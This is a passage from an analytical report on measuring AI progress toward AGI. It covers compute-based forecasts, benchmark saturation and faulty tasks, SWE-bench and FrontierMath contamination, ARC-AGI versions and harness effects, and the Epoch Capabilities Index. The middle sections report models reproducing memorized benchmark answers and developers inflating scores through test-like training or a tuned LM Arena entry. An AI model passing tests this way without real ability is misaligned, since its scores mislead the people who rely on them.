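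The record is a good reason not to treat compute as an arbitrary choice, but it does not show how much compute is enough. The upper limit also holds only if the compute-intensive approach would work at all. Yudkowsky doubted that it would and suspected that a scaled-up GPT-3 would level off not far above GPT-3's abilities. Language models have since well exceeded that level, although their developers have changed the training methods as well as the scale.

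Other defenders tried to explain why compute might predict progress even when breakthroughs matter. In the discussion beneath Yudkowsky's essay, Carl Shulman argued that more computing power lets researchers run more experiments and makes new kinds of algorithm worth trying. Mark Xu added that each algorithm eventually stops improving with extra compute, but researchers tend to find a successor in time to keep progress going. This would reconcile a smooth trend with Yudkowsky's examples from 2006. Vanessa Kosoy, who had pressed them on those examples, still found it suspicious that one smooth relationship would hold across very different algorithms.

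### Which numbers proved wrong

By early 2026 many people in the field expected AGI well before 2052. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* re-examined Cotra's assumptions using John Crox's 2025 comparison. Crox had examined Tom Davidson's later version of the model using figures from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends.

Cotra and Davidson came close on the price of computation and on how much companies would spend, so they more or less foresaw the boom in data centres. They did not account for companies running each training job for longer. Their big mistake was to expect algorithms to become only about 1.3 times more efficient each year, whereas Epoch AI's figure was 3. Multiplied together, their forecasts implied that AI developers' resources would grow 3.6-fold a year, but the actual growth was 10.7-fold. A ten-billion-fold increase takes eighteen years at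 the first rate and less than ten at the second.

Cotra wrote that she had spent the least time on this part of the model. Her main source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who measured how much computation it took to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. By 2019 the best methods needed 44 times less, a halving about every sixteen months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI because it is a broader goal, with no simple test for researchers to optimise directly. But even the unadjusted figure is an improvement of only about 1.7 times a year, so her caution explains just part of the error. Astral Codex Ten attributes the error to the choice of task. Matching AlexNet was easy by later standards, and algorithms have improved much faster on hard tasks, where there was more left to gain.

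When Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's model, it gave a date of 2030, which Alexander took as a sign that the method had been nearly right. The correction shows that one badly estimated input can move the answer by decades. It also shows that Alexander's 2022 experiment, which sped up algorithmic progress only to the AlexNet rate, had made the model look less sensitive to its inputs than it was. But Crox corrected the growth rates, which researchers can check against data. Nobody can yet check the anchors, because AGI has not arrived at 10^33 FLOP or at any other level. Alexander's evidence for the anchors is that they fit how far AI still seems to be from AGI, but the new date's agreement with current opinion is not an independent test of them.

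In the review, Alexander also concludes that Yudkowsky was right to call Cotra's date too late, but that the new approach Yudkowsky expected to replace deep learning had not appeared.

### Effective compute

Crox's comparison uses effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If a company uses four times as much computation as it did last year, and its methods need a third as much computation for the same result, its effective compute has grown twelvefold. The gain from algorithms depends heavily on how researchers measure it.

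In chess, the relative importance of hardware and software seems to depend on the standard of play chosen. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who had advised Cotra, compared the program that won the 1995 computer chess championship with modern ones. Modern software could have won that championship with about fifty times less computation, while modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning by a factor of well over a thousand, so hardware seems to have mattered more. But software looked far more important for reaching the standard of 2015, because the old programs could hardly get there however much computation they used.

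Estimates for language models differ just as widely. Epoch AI has estimated that the training compute of leading models grows about 5 times a year. With that growth held fixed, the published estimates of algorithmic progress give very different totals:

| Algorithmic gain per year | Effective compute after one year | After two years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 times | 15-fold | 225-fold |
| 6 times | 30-fold | 900-fold |
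| 16 times | 80-fold | 6,400-fold |
| 60 times | 300-fold | 90,000-fold |

Growth in physical compute is also uncertain. Crox's comparison, which also draws on companies' plans for the next few years, uses a growth factor of 3.6 instead of 5. At that rate, even the figure in the top row falls to about 115-fold over two years.

Estimates of algorithmic progress differ partly because researchers hold different things constant. In 2024 a team at Epoch AI studied how well language models predict text and found that the computation needed for a given accuracy had halved about every eight months, with an uncertainty range of five to fourteen months. Halving every eight months means falling by a factor of a little under 3 each year. Accuracy at predicting text mostly reflects the first stage of training. Benchmark scores also reflect improvements in later stages, when developers train a model to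 follow instructions or reason through a problem, so comparing scores can give a faster rate. Scores can also reflect practice for the benchmarks themselves.

The range from 16 to 60 covers only catch-up progress, which is how quickly the training compute needed to match an earlier model's ability falls. Unlike the first company to reach an ability, followers know that it is achievable and roughly which methods work, and they can train on text written by stronger models. None of this helps the leading company build something better than its own best model. The last two rows of the table therefore overstate how quickly the frontier moves, though they may describe progress for a company trying to catch up.

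### More ability from less compute

GPT-5, released in August 2025, is more capable than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier, but Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less compute to train it. OpenAI had invested very heavily in the first stage of training for GPT-4.5, then found that it could gain more, for less money, by expanding the later stages that teach a model to reason. Epoch AI expected training runs to start growing again. METR also found that extra compute did not explain why Anthropic's models had recently begun improving faster.

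GPT-5's effective compute was probably still higher because its training methods were better, but researchers infer the improvement in methods from how well the models perform. If they count every unexplained gain in ability as a gain from algorithms, effective compute will always rise with ability and can't serve as independent evidence of progress. Training compute also leaves out the computation a model uses while answering, and since 2024 developers have improved results by letting models work on a problem for longer.

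Developers have also stopped publishing the training compute of their leading models. OpenAI withheld it, along with the size of the model, when it released GPT-4 in 2023. Outside researchers now have to estimate it from clues such as how many chips a company had, how long it probably ran them and how much it spent. Epoch AI's comparison of GPT-5 with GPT-4.5 is an estimate of this kind.

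## Scores on individual benchmarks

AI companies have become secretive about training compute, but they still publish benchmark scores with almost every new model. Scores also seem closer to what forecasters want to know, because they reflect what a system can do rather than what it took to build. The difficulties of using scores to measure progress show up in three well-known benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, in which models repair software; FrontierMath Tier 4, which consists of research-level mathematics problems; and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions from many academic subjects.

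### Making and marking a test

To make a benchmark, researchers collect tasks, choose a rule for marking the answers and, ideally, measure how well people do. They then run a model on every task and report the percentage it gets right. The marking usually has to be automatic, because it is expensive to pay experts to read hundreds of answers from every new model.

SWE-bench, which appeared in 2023, avoids this by taking its tasks from the history of real software. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the procedure. Each task began as a bug report or request that a programmer later resolved in one of twelve open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code from before the fix, and writes its own fix. To get credit, its code must pass every test in two sets that the model cannot see. One set fails on the old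 code and should pass once the problem is fixed, and the other checks that the fix has not broken anything else. Many of the original tasks were vague or had unfair tests, so in 2024 OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

Each FrontierMath problem has a definite answer, often a whole number, which the model submits as a short program. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, mathematicians wrote the problems for the benchmark, and a typical one takes a researcher in the relevant field several hours. Tier 4 is the hardest group. Epoch AI keeps all but a few of the problems private.

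The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI collected the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam from nearly a thousand specialists. Each question is multiple-choice or has a short, exact answer. The organisers kept only questions that the leading models of 2024 got wrong, so the very low first scores were partly a result of this selection.

A score also depends on the harness, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that the organization substantially upgraded its harness in February 2026 and runs only the 484 tasks it could get to work reliably on its own machines. Two published scores for the same model can therefore differ.

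### Saturation

| Benchmark | Around launch | Afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified | about 33% (August 2024) | 74.9% (August 2025), 80.9% (February 2026), 93.9% (later in 2026) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5% (July 2025) | 13% (October 2025), 38% (March 2026), 88% (June 2026), 97.6% (September 2026) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | just under 10% (January 2025) | about 40% without web search (early 2026) |

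A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified after eighteen months, and Tier 4 lasted fourteen months. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its flagship model, describes Tier 4 as saturated, and Astra's score of 97.6% supports this. Two of the 43 problems are public and Epoch AI scores models on the other 41, so Astra missed only one.

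Scores on Humanity's Last Exam have approached the maximum more slowly, and the exam also ranks models differently. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post, notes that Astra came last on this exam among the models in OpenAI's comparison.

These lifespans are normal. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, reports that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years. (Language models drafted most of the review, and RAND's researchers directed and checked the work.) Its main example is MMLU, a multiple-choice test of expert knowledge in 57 subjects. GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, and later models clustered in the high 80s, just under the roughly 90% that human experts score.

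A benchmark can saturate because models really improve, so saturation is not a fault in itself. But scores rise so irregularly on the way there that they are hard to forecast. GPT-5 Pro held the Tier 4 record of 13% in October 2025, one problem ahead of its nearest rival, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. The best score had risen by about eight points since July, and extending that trend would have given a little over 40% by September 2026. Progress on SWE-bench Verified slowed instead, with a gain of only six points in the six months before OpenAI stopped using it. To find out whether the models or the test caused the slowdown, OpenAI examined the tasks that models kept failing.

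### Faulty tasks

OpenAI selected 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six experienced engineers review each one. They found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). Usually, the tests rejected correct fixes. In one task, from a code-checking tool called pylint, the tests require a function named `get_annotation`, a name the task description never mentions, so a programmer who fixed the problem but gave the function another name would fail. In other tasks, the tests cover work that the description leaves out. For example, one description covers a single fix to a mathematics library, but the tests come from an update that included three.

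The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 found hard, so it is not the error rate of the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty tasks are about 16% of the 500, so if no model could pass them, the highest possible score would be around 84%. But an Anthropic model has since scored 93.9%, so it failed about thirty tasks and must have passed at least fifty of the faulty ones. It may have guessed what the hidden tests required or remembered it from training.

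FrontierMath had a similar problem. In May 2026 a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After people checked the flags, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12 in June, a total of 42% of the original 350. In Tier 4 it corrected or removed 19 of the 50 problems. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reports that the corrections raised every model's score but left the ranking largely unchanged.

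The 5% score from July 2025 and the 97.6% score from September 2026 therefore come from different versions of the test, but this accounts for little of the rise. A score of 5% is two or three problems. Even if every faulty problem had been impossible to solve, the best model at launch would have solved only about a tenth of the sound ones.

Some of the official answers in Humanity's Last Exam are disputed. In 2025 FutureHouse, a research non-profit, checked the chemistry and biology questions and found that published research contradicted the official answers to about 29% of them. The exam's organisers did their own check and estimated about 18%. They had selected questions that models got wrong, which may have increased the share of faulty ones, because a model that answers correctly is marked wrong if the official answer is wrong.

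Errors like these do little harm while models score 10%, but near the top of the scale they can account for most of the remaining failures. Epoch AI once judged the error rate of SWE-bench Verified to be "relatively low", but now labels the benchmark "Flawed". OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited that as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* describes how AI agents investigated the tasks before five engineers reviewed each suspect task. About 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken, according to NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws*.

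### Contamination

The SWE-bench tasks and their official repairs come from public projects. AI developers train their models on public code, so a model may have seen the answers before it is tested. OpenAI first noticed this in GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One of them requires a setting called `edit_only`, which the task description does not ask for. GPT-5.2 added the setting after noting in its written reasoning that a later version of the software had introduced it.

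OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three other models about every task, in up to fifteen exchanges each, to test what they had memorized. All three had memorized some of the answers. Given only a task's reference code, Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the task's description and its official fix, including the line numbers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment word for word.

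OpenAI concluded that gains on SWE-bench Verified no longer reflect meaningful gains in real programming. This goes further than the evidence, because the transcripts show that models remember particular tasks but not how much this raises their scores. OpenAI was also not a neutral judge, since Anthropic held the record at the time, though OpenAI did publish the examples that reflected badly on its own model.

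A better way to measure the effect is to write a new test of the same kind and see how far the score falls. OpenAI did this with ExploitBench, in which a model has to turn known security flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI worried that the model had already seen those flaws in training, so it built a second version from flaws discovered in the previous three months. noze reports that Astra scored 39% on that version. Some of the drop may be due to the new flaws being harder, but it is too large for anyone to trust the first score.

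### Training toward the test

A developer can also raise a model's score without leaked answers, by training it heavily on tasks that resemble the test. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI estimated how much memorization and such training added to scores on GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic problems. They wrote more than a thousand new problems of the same style and difficulty, kept them private, and tested models on both sets. The worst-affected models scored about eight percentage points lower on the new problems, while the leading models of the time scored almost the same on both sets. Scores tended to drop more for models that could predict the text of the old problems more accurately.

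FrontierMath provides a newer comparison, because OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has access to much of it. Epoch AI withholds the rest. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives the results for GPT-5.4 Pro on both parts:

| | Material OpenAI had | Material Epoch AI withheld |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |
| Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |

The first row shows the pattern that would be expected if OpenAI had trained on the problems it could see, and the second row shows the reverse. Neither difference is statistically significant. The Tier 4 comparison is between groups of only 28 and 20 problems, so it could have detected only a very large advantage. It still counts against the suspicion that OpenAI's access explains the rise in Tier 4 scores. That suspicion was reasonable because, according to Sarma and colleagues, the mathematicians who wrote problems for FrontierMath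 learned of OpenAI's access only on the day the company announced its o3 results.

They also describe a cruder case, in which Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in LM Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes. Meta had tuned that version for a pleasing conversational style, and it differed substantially from the model the company released.

### What a benchmark leaves out

Sarma and colleagues trace the failure of public benchmarks to a form of Goodhart's law. This explanation fits Meta's entry in LM Arena well, but not the errors in FrontierMath, which mathematicians made without anyone trying to raise a score. Sarma and colleagues also object in their review that a model that scores 95% on a test of reasoning may only have learned to handle that format of question. This objection would remain even if every question were sound and no model had ever seen one.

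Newman's complaint that people test AI on whatever is easy to test applies here too. According to Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks*, traditional benchmarks were text-only, easy to grade, quick to complete, and made up of tasks at which experts still beat AI. Much of what people do at work lacks at least one of these features. A manager deciding whether to close a branch, for example, may not know for years whether the decision was right, and even then people will disagree. Because researchers don't leave such tasks out at random, a score on the tasks they keep is a poor estimate of performance on the others, and adding more tasks of the same kind doesn't fix this.

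Software repair shows the gap well because a person can check a passing answer more thoroughly than the automatic tests do. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR asked four programmers who maintain three of the benchmark's twelve projects whether they would accept AI repairs that had passed all the tests. The programmers would have rejected many of them. The sample covers only 95 of the 500 tasks, and the AI had no chance to revise a rejected repair, which a human programmer would normally get. The tasks are also small, with the official repairs in the sample changing about seventeen lines of code on average.

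A few months after Epoch AI corrected Tier 4, *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, introduced a test made of unsolved mathematics problems. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, chose 68 of the open questions associated with Paul Erdős for their interest and difficulty. A model has to settle each one with a formal proof that a computer can check, on a budget of $300. Astra settled two problems, a score of 3%.

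No human had solved any of the 68 problems, so the result doesn't show a failure to reach human level, and two solutions at $300 each is impressive. OpenAI says Astra has also helped solve other long-standing problems. But the 97.6% score, taken alone, could exaggerate how close research mathematics is to being finished, because Tier 4 problems have answers that their authors already know, and a model can reach a correct number without being able to prove it.

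None of these scores meets condition (b), the requirement that some level of the measure reliably implies AGI. Sarma and colleagues point out that a system that outperforms people in 80% of fields might be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what is in the other 20%. The percentage also has no natural unit. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* argues that a benchmark's scale is most suspect when its tasks are very mixed, nobody can say exactly what it measures, and no principle determines which tasks are included. Humanity's Last Exam has at least two of these problems, since it mixes classics with organic chemistry and its questions were chosen because models failed them.

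### What scores can still answer

Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, thinks a good benchmark can still help answer a larger question about AI than whether it can do one particular task. His *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (Epoch AI, 2026) lists such questions. Some are mainly about business and geopolitics, such as whether the gap between leading and trailing developers is the same in every field. Another, whether AI can carry out AI research, has more to do with how fast AGI might arrive than with how to recognise it. Four directly concern how general a system is.

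The first is whether skills a model learns in training carry over to unfamiliar tasks. Burnham has some evidence that they do. Models have improved at puzzles from a game that Epoch AI has not named and that developers are unlikely to have trained them on. They also write large programs nearly as well in obscure programming languages as in common ones. He is less sure about tasks whose answers are hard to verify, which benchmarks tend to leave out.

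He also asks why scores on different benchmarks rise together. Some general ability may raise them all, or companies may simply buy training data for every field at once. A high average score would be a sign of generality only under the first explanation, and Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, cannot show which explanation is right.

A third question is whether AI can move from narrow tasks to messy, open-ended jobs. Burnham's favourite test of this is a real café that an AI agent owns and runs. He expects more of this work to be done as repeated case studies, which would be more realistic than a conventional benchmark but harder to turn into a trend line.

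The last is whether a model can learn as it goes along. Epoch AI tests this by having models play a long and complicated board game repeatedly. The models play tolerably well from the start but have so far improved little or not at all with practice. For anyone who defines intelligence as the ability to pick up new skills, as Chollet does, this result is more telling than a perfect score in mathematics. If models do begin to learn this way, no benchmark run before release will show the limit of what they can do afterwards.

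## ARC-AGI: learning unfamiliar tasks

Chollet published the first version of his test in 2019, while he was an engineer at Google. In the accompanying paper, *On the Measure of Intelligence*, he explained why ordinary benchmarks miss the ability to pick up new skills. The test, now known as ARC-AGI, consists of puzzles that people can solve without special knowledge. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that Chollet founded with the entrepreneur Mike Knoop, has since released two harder versions.

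### Chollet's definition

Chollet argues that a program's skill at a task says little about its intelligence, because developers can raise that skill as far as they like by writing in their own knowledge or giving the program practically unlimited practice. IBM built chess knowledge into Deep Blue, and DeepMind had AlphaZero play millions of games against itself. A person who plays decent chess after a few dozen games has learned far more from each game than AlphaZero did.

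His formal definition turns this into a ratio. In simplified form:

intelligence = average over tasks of (*V* × *D*) / (*P* + *E*)

*V* is the value the tester places on reaching a certain skill level at a task. *D*, the generalisation difficulty, is how much the task demands beyond what the system could copy from its practice. *P* is the relevant knowledge the system has before it starts, and *E* is the relevant new information it receives while learning.

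Suppose two systems reach the same skill at the same game, and both start with 10 units of relevant knowledge. The first needs 10 units of experience and the second needs 990. Both get the same credit for the skill, but the measure divides it by knowledge plus experience, which is 20 for the first system and 1,000 for the second. The first system therefore counts as fifty times as intelligent on this task.

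Nobody can compute these quantities for a real system. Chollet defines them using the length of the shortest program that does a given job, and mathematicians have proved that no general method can find that length. The average also requires a list of tasks and a weight for each, which again raises Muehlhauser's problem of how to divide up human abilities.

The puzzles are Chollet's practical substitute. They require only what he calls core knowledge, which people acquire in early childhood, such as the idea that objects persist or that shapes can be symmetrical. Each puzzle has its own rule and comes with only a few examples. If test-takers have similar knowledge and get the same small amount of practice, differences in their scores should reflect differences in efficiency.

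### Two tests made of coloured grids

In one puzzle from the 2019 test, the solver sees several pairs of grids. The first grid in each pair is three squares by three, with some squares coloured and the rest black. The second is nine by nine, so it divides into nine blocks, each the size of the first grid. Wherever the small grid has a coloured square, the matching block of the large grid contains a copy of the small grid. The other blocks are black. The solver then gets a new small grid and has to draw the large grid that goes with it.

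AI systems did badly at such puzzles for years. The winning program in a 2020 competition solved 20% of them. Developers then scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold by early 2024, but the best score rose only to about 34%, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025). This is an exception to the usual link between training compute and test scores. Scores rose sharply in December 2024 with OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers. It scored nearly 76% with a modest amount of computation, according to Data Phoenix's *The newly released ARC-AGI-2 brings new challenges for reasoning models*. Maginative's *The ARC Prize will Become a Nonprofit that Benchmarks AGI* gives its best score as 87.5%.

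ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It kept the coloured grids but made the rules harder, for example by requiring the solver to apply several rules in sequence or work out what a symbol stands for. People took about five minutes per puzzle, up from thirty seconds on the first test. ARC Prize (2025) announced that each puzzle had been solved by at least two people within two attempts, while language models without a reasoning stage scored zero. eWeek reported an average of 60% for the human panel and 1% for OpenAI's o1-pro, which cost $200 a puzzle. The best models scored about 3% in May 2025. By July 2026, Anthropic's newest model had scored 90.4%, well above the human panel's average (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026).

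The foundation does not believe that better reasoning explains all of this rise. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the next version, describes how a developer could have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning. The private puzzles would then no longer be unfamiliar, even if nobody had leaked them. The foundation suspects that this happened, by accident or on purpose. As evidence, it cites Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which received the grids as numbers and in its reasoning translated 3 into green and 6 into magenta. ARC-AGI uses the same color code, but the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the test.

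This shows that the model had learned the format, which isn't surprising given how many practice puzzles the foundation has published. We can't tell from this how much the practice raised the scores. If it did raise them, they overstate efficiency by Chollet's definition, because the model started with more relevant knowledge than the test accounts for.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 simple video games. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) calls this the first major change of format since 2019. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares and can press a few keys or click on a square. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. Nobody explains the rules, the controls or how to win. Models are told only that they are playing a game, should try to win, and should reply with an action.

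A player therefore has to explore, work out how the game behaves, guess the goal, and plan a way to reach it. In the maze-like game tu93, for instance, the player has to deal with guards and moving patrols. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels require the player to combine what they have learned. The designers left out words, numbers, pictures of familiar things such as keys, and conventions such as green for "go".

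To make practice less useful, the foundation published only 25 of the games. It keeps 55 hidden for testing commercial models and another 55 for its competition. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and mostly work differently.

The foundation also tested each game on ten members of the public and kept those that at least two of them finished. So when it says humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that somebody could finish each one, not that a typical person can finish them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's records that the average tester scored 48% on the public games, which are the easier ones. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, writes instead that people reliably score above 90%.

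### Counting actions

The score compares how many actions a model and a person need to finish a level the first time they see it. The foundation ranks the people who finished the level by their number of actions and takes the middle one as the human baseline. If that person needed *h* actions and the model needed *a*, the model's score for the level is:

(*h* / *a*)²

A model that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many would get 1%. Because the ratio is squared, a model scores poorly if it tries moves at random until something works. A model can score up to 115% on a level by beating the human baseline. To save money, the foundation stops a model once it has used five times the human number of actions. The model's private reasoning does not count as an action, however long it takes.

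Later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the fifth is worth 5/15. Imagine a model that matches people on level one, takes twice as many actions as they do on levels two and three, and then gets stuck:

(1 × 100% + 2 × 25% + 3 × 25%) / 15 = 15%

It has finished three-fifths of the levels but scores only 15%. (The public games are usually longer than this, since *Schema* (2026), a paper on a method for playing them, counts 183 levels in the 25 games.)

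The baseline is demanding in that it leaves out everyone who failed to finish the level, but it is easier than the foundation's original one. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes the original rules, under which the baseline was set by the second-best of the ten players and a model got no extra credit for beating it. The best score at release was 0.37% in the March results and 0.50% in the paper's April version.

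These are the main results on the 55 games reserved for commercial models:

| Model | Date | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | by July 2026 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | by July 2026 | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July 2026 | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 62.7% |

The GPT-5.5 score comes from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, and the Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol scores come from Alberto.

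### One model, two scores

On the day Astra came out, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a second score for the model, 99.9%, on the same games but with a different harness. The foundation's Standard harness treats every model alike and lets it carry forward any notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also uses features that OpenAI designed for its models. It preserves the model's private reasoning from one action to the next and condenses the record of a game when it gets too long.

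| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did much better with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. The best run with the adapter also cost less, about $19,000 instead of $26,000.

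OpenAI had found the reason in July while investigating why GPT-5.6 Sol played so badly. The official harness threw away the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn from its past moves and brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed old material instead of deleting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

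The foundation had good reasons to be wary of harnesses. Researchers at Duke University had built one for Opus 4.6 after studying three of the public games. It raised the model's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. The harness contained strategies that people had worked out, so its success was partly due to human reasoning. In Chollet's terms, the researchers had added to the system's prior knowledge.

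A working memory is different because it contains nothing about the games. The people in the foundation's tests could remember their thoughts from a moment earlier, and nobody considered that unfair. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepted the distinction, ruling out harnesses built for the test but allowing general settings that any customer can use, as long as the foundation reports them along with the cost. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes the adapter as closed to rival developers, while The Next Web notes that any developer can call the features the adapter uses. Both descriptions can be true because OpenAI's customers can use those features, but Anthropic can't use them to run Claude.

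Both of Astra's scores therefore describe a model together with some software. The 62.7% is better for comparing Astra with other models under the same conditions, such as Sol, which scored 7.8%, while the 99.9% is better for judging what a customer could get Astra to do. Headlines that compared 99.9% with 7.8% overstated the improvement because the two scores were obtained under different conditions.

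The harness accounts for only part of the improvement. With the same two kinds of help, Sol scored 38.3% on the easier public games, while Astra scored 99.9% on the harder hidden ones.

The effect of the harness also weakens the conclusion people drew from near-zero scores in the spring, that models could not learn an unfamiliar game. Some of those failures happened because the software kept erasing what the models had worked out.

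### Whether the gains were real progress

After ARC-AGI-3 was released, Chollet told Fast Company that any rapid improvement in scores would represent real progress toward AGI, as Semafor paraphrased him. The best score then rose from under 1% to 62.7% in less than six months, which put his claim to the test.

Most of the published evidence supports it. Astra played hidden games that the foundation had designed to differ from the public ones. With the adapter and maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. In its notes, it recorded objects, positions and rules in a compact code of its own, and it used these notes to plan several moves ahead, which would be hard to do by memorising answers. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that the foundation had likewise credited the July gain to stronger logical reasoning.

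But "any" is too strong. As the foundation explains in its own paper, a developer could raise a model's score by training it on many invented games in the same style, without improving it at anything else. The foundation promises to discount such gains only "to the extent possible". Outsiders don't know what OpenAI trained Astra on, so they can't rule out such training. A test in a new format would help settle the question, much as new tasks did for ExploitBench.

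The score counts what a player experiences during the game, but Chollet's definition also divides by prior knowledge, which for Astra includes everything useful it retained from training. Astra may have needed half as many actions as people because it learns more efficiently, or because it began with more relevant knowledge. Restricting the games to core knowledge reduces this problem but can't remove it, since a model trained on a large part of the internet has been trained on descriptions of many games.

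The score also doesn't account for the cost of computation. Astra's best run cost about $340 per game, while the foundation paid its testers roughly $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

Attempts to extrapolate progress on ARC-AGI have a mixed record. Scores on the first test barely rose for four years, and then models beat it within months. When the best score on ARC-AGI-3 was 7.8%, Alberto extrapolated the trend and expected saturation by the end of 2026, which was slightly too cautious if the adapter result counts. The foundation had expected models to keep needing many more actions than people even after they learned to finish the games, but it found that once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. Scores can therefore jump as soon as models begin to work the games out.

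### Whether the goal moves

ARC Prize called Astra's result a step change and "meaningful progress towards generalization". Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, said in OpenAI's announcement that the model had effectively reached human parity on the benchmark. But the foundation did not claim that Astra is AGI, and Knoop wrote that there was not enough evidence to call it that. The foundation explained that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. It said it is considering what the next test should measure.

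This invites the charge that the foundation moves the goal whenever a machine reaches it. The first test lasted about five years, the second about sixteen months and the third less than six months. Each time, the foundation responded by releasing or planning a harder version. TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026) reports plans for a new version every year up to the fifth.

The foundation can reply that it never promised that a high score would demonstrate AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and it describes each version of the test as a measure of the remaining gap between current AI and AGI. Doing well on each version is then necessary for AGI but not sufficient, as with chess. The foundation said this before the scores rose, which makes it harder to dismiss as an excuse.

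The reply is sound, but it means that no score on any version can meet Muehlhauser's condition (b). The series could indicate AGI only by ending. When o3 did well on the first test, Chollet wrote that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. ARC Prize (2025) similarly wrote that future versions would shrink the gap "towards zero". This sets a fixed criterion for AGI, although designers might fail to find such tasks only because they had run out of ideas.

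The topics under discussion for the next test make this harder to judge. They include open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI. Most people can't do AI research. If the foundation drops the requirement that ordinary people find the tasks easy, a model could fail the new test even if it had every ability an ordinary person has, and the foundation would find it much harder to answer the criticism that it has moved the goal.

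## The Epoch Capabilities Index: many benchmarks on one scale

Like the ARC-AGI tests, most benchmarks can distinguish between models for only a year or two. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that the original GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 is far more capable, and that OpenAI's o1 and o3 would both score almost perfectly on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. No single benchmark covers the whole range from weak models to strong ones, so none can show a long trend.

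Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind addressed this by combining many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI publishes regularly updated scores on a scale of this kind, called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

### How the scale works

The method comes from item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different exams. Each model has a capability *C*. Each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*, and the model's expected score on it is:

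score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The formula gives an S-shaped logistic curve, the same kind that Elo ratings use to predict chess results, with the benchmark in place of the opponent.

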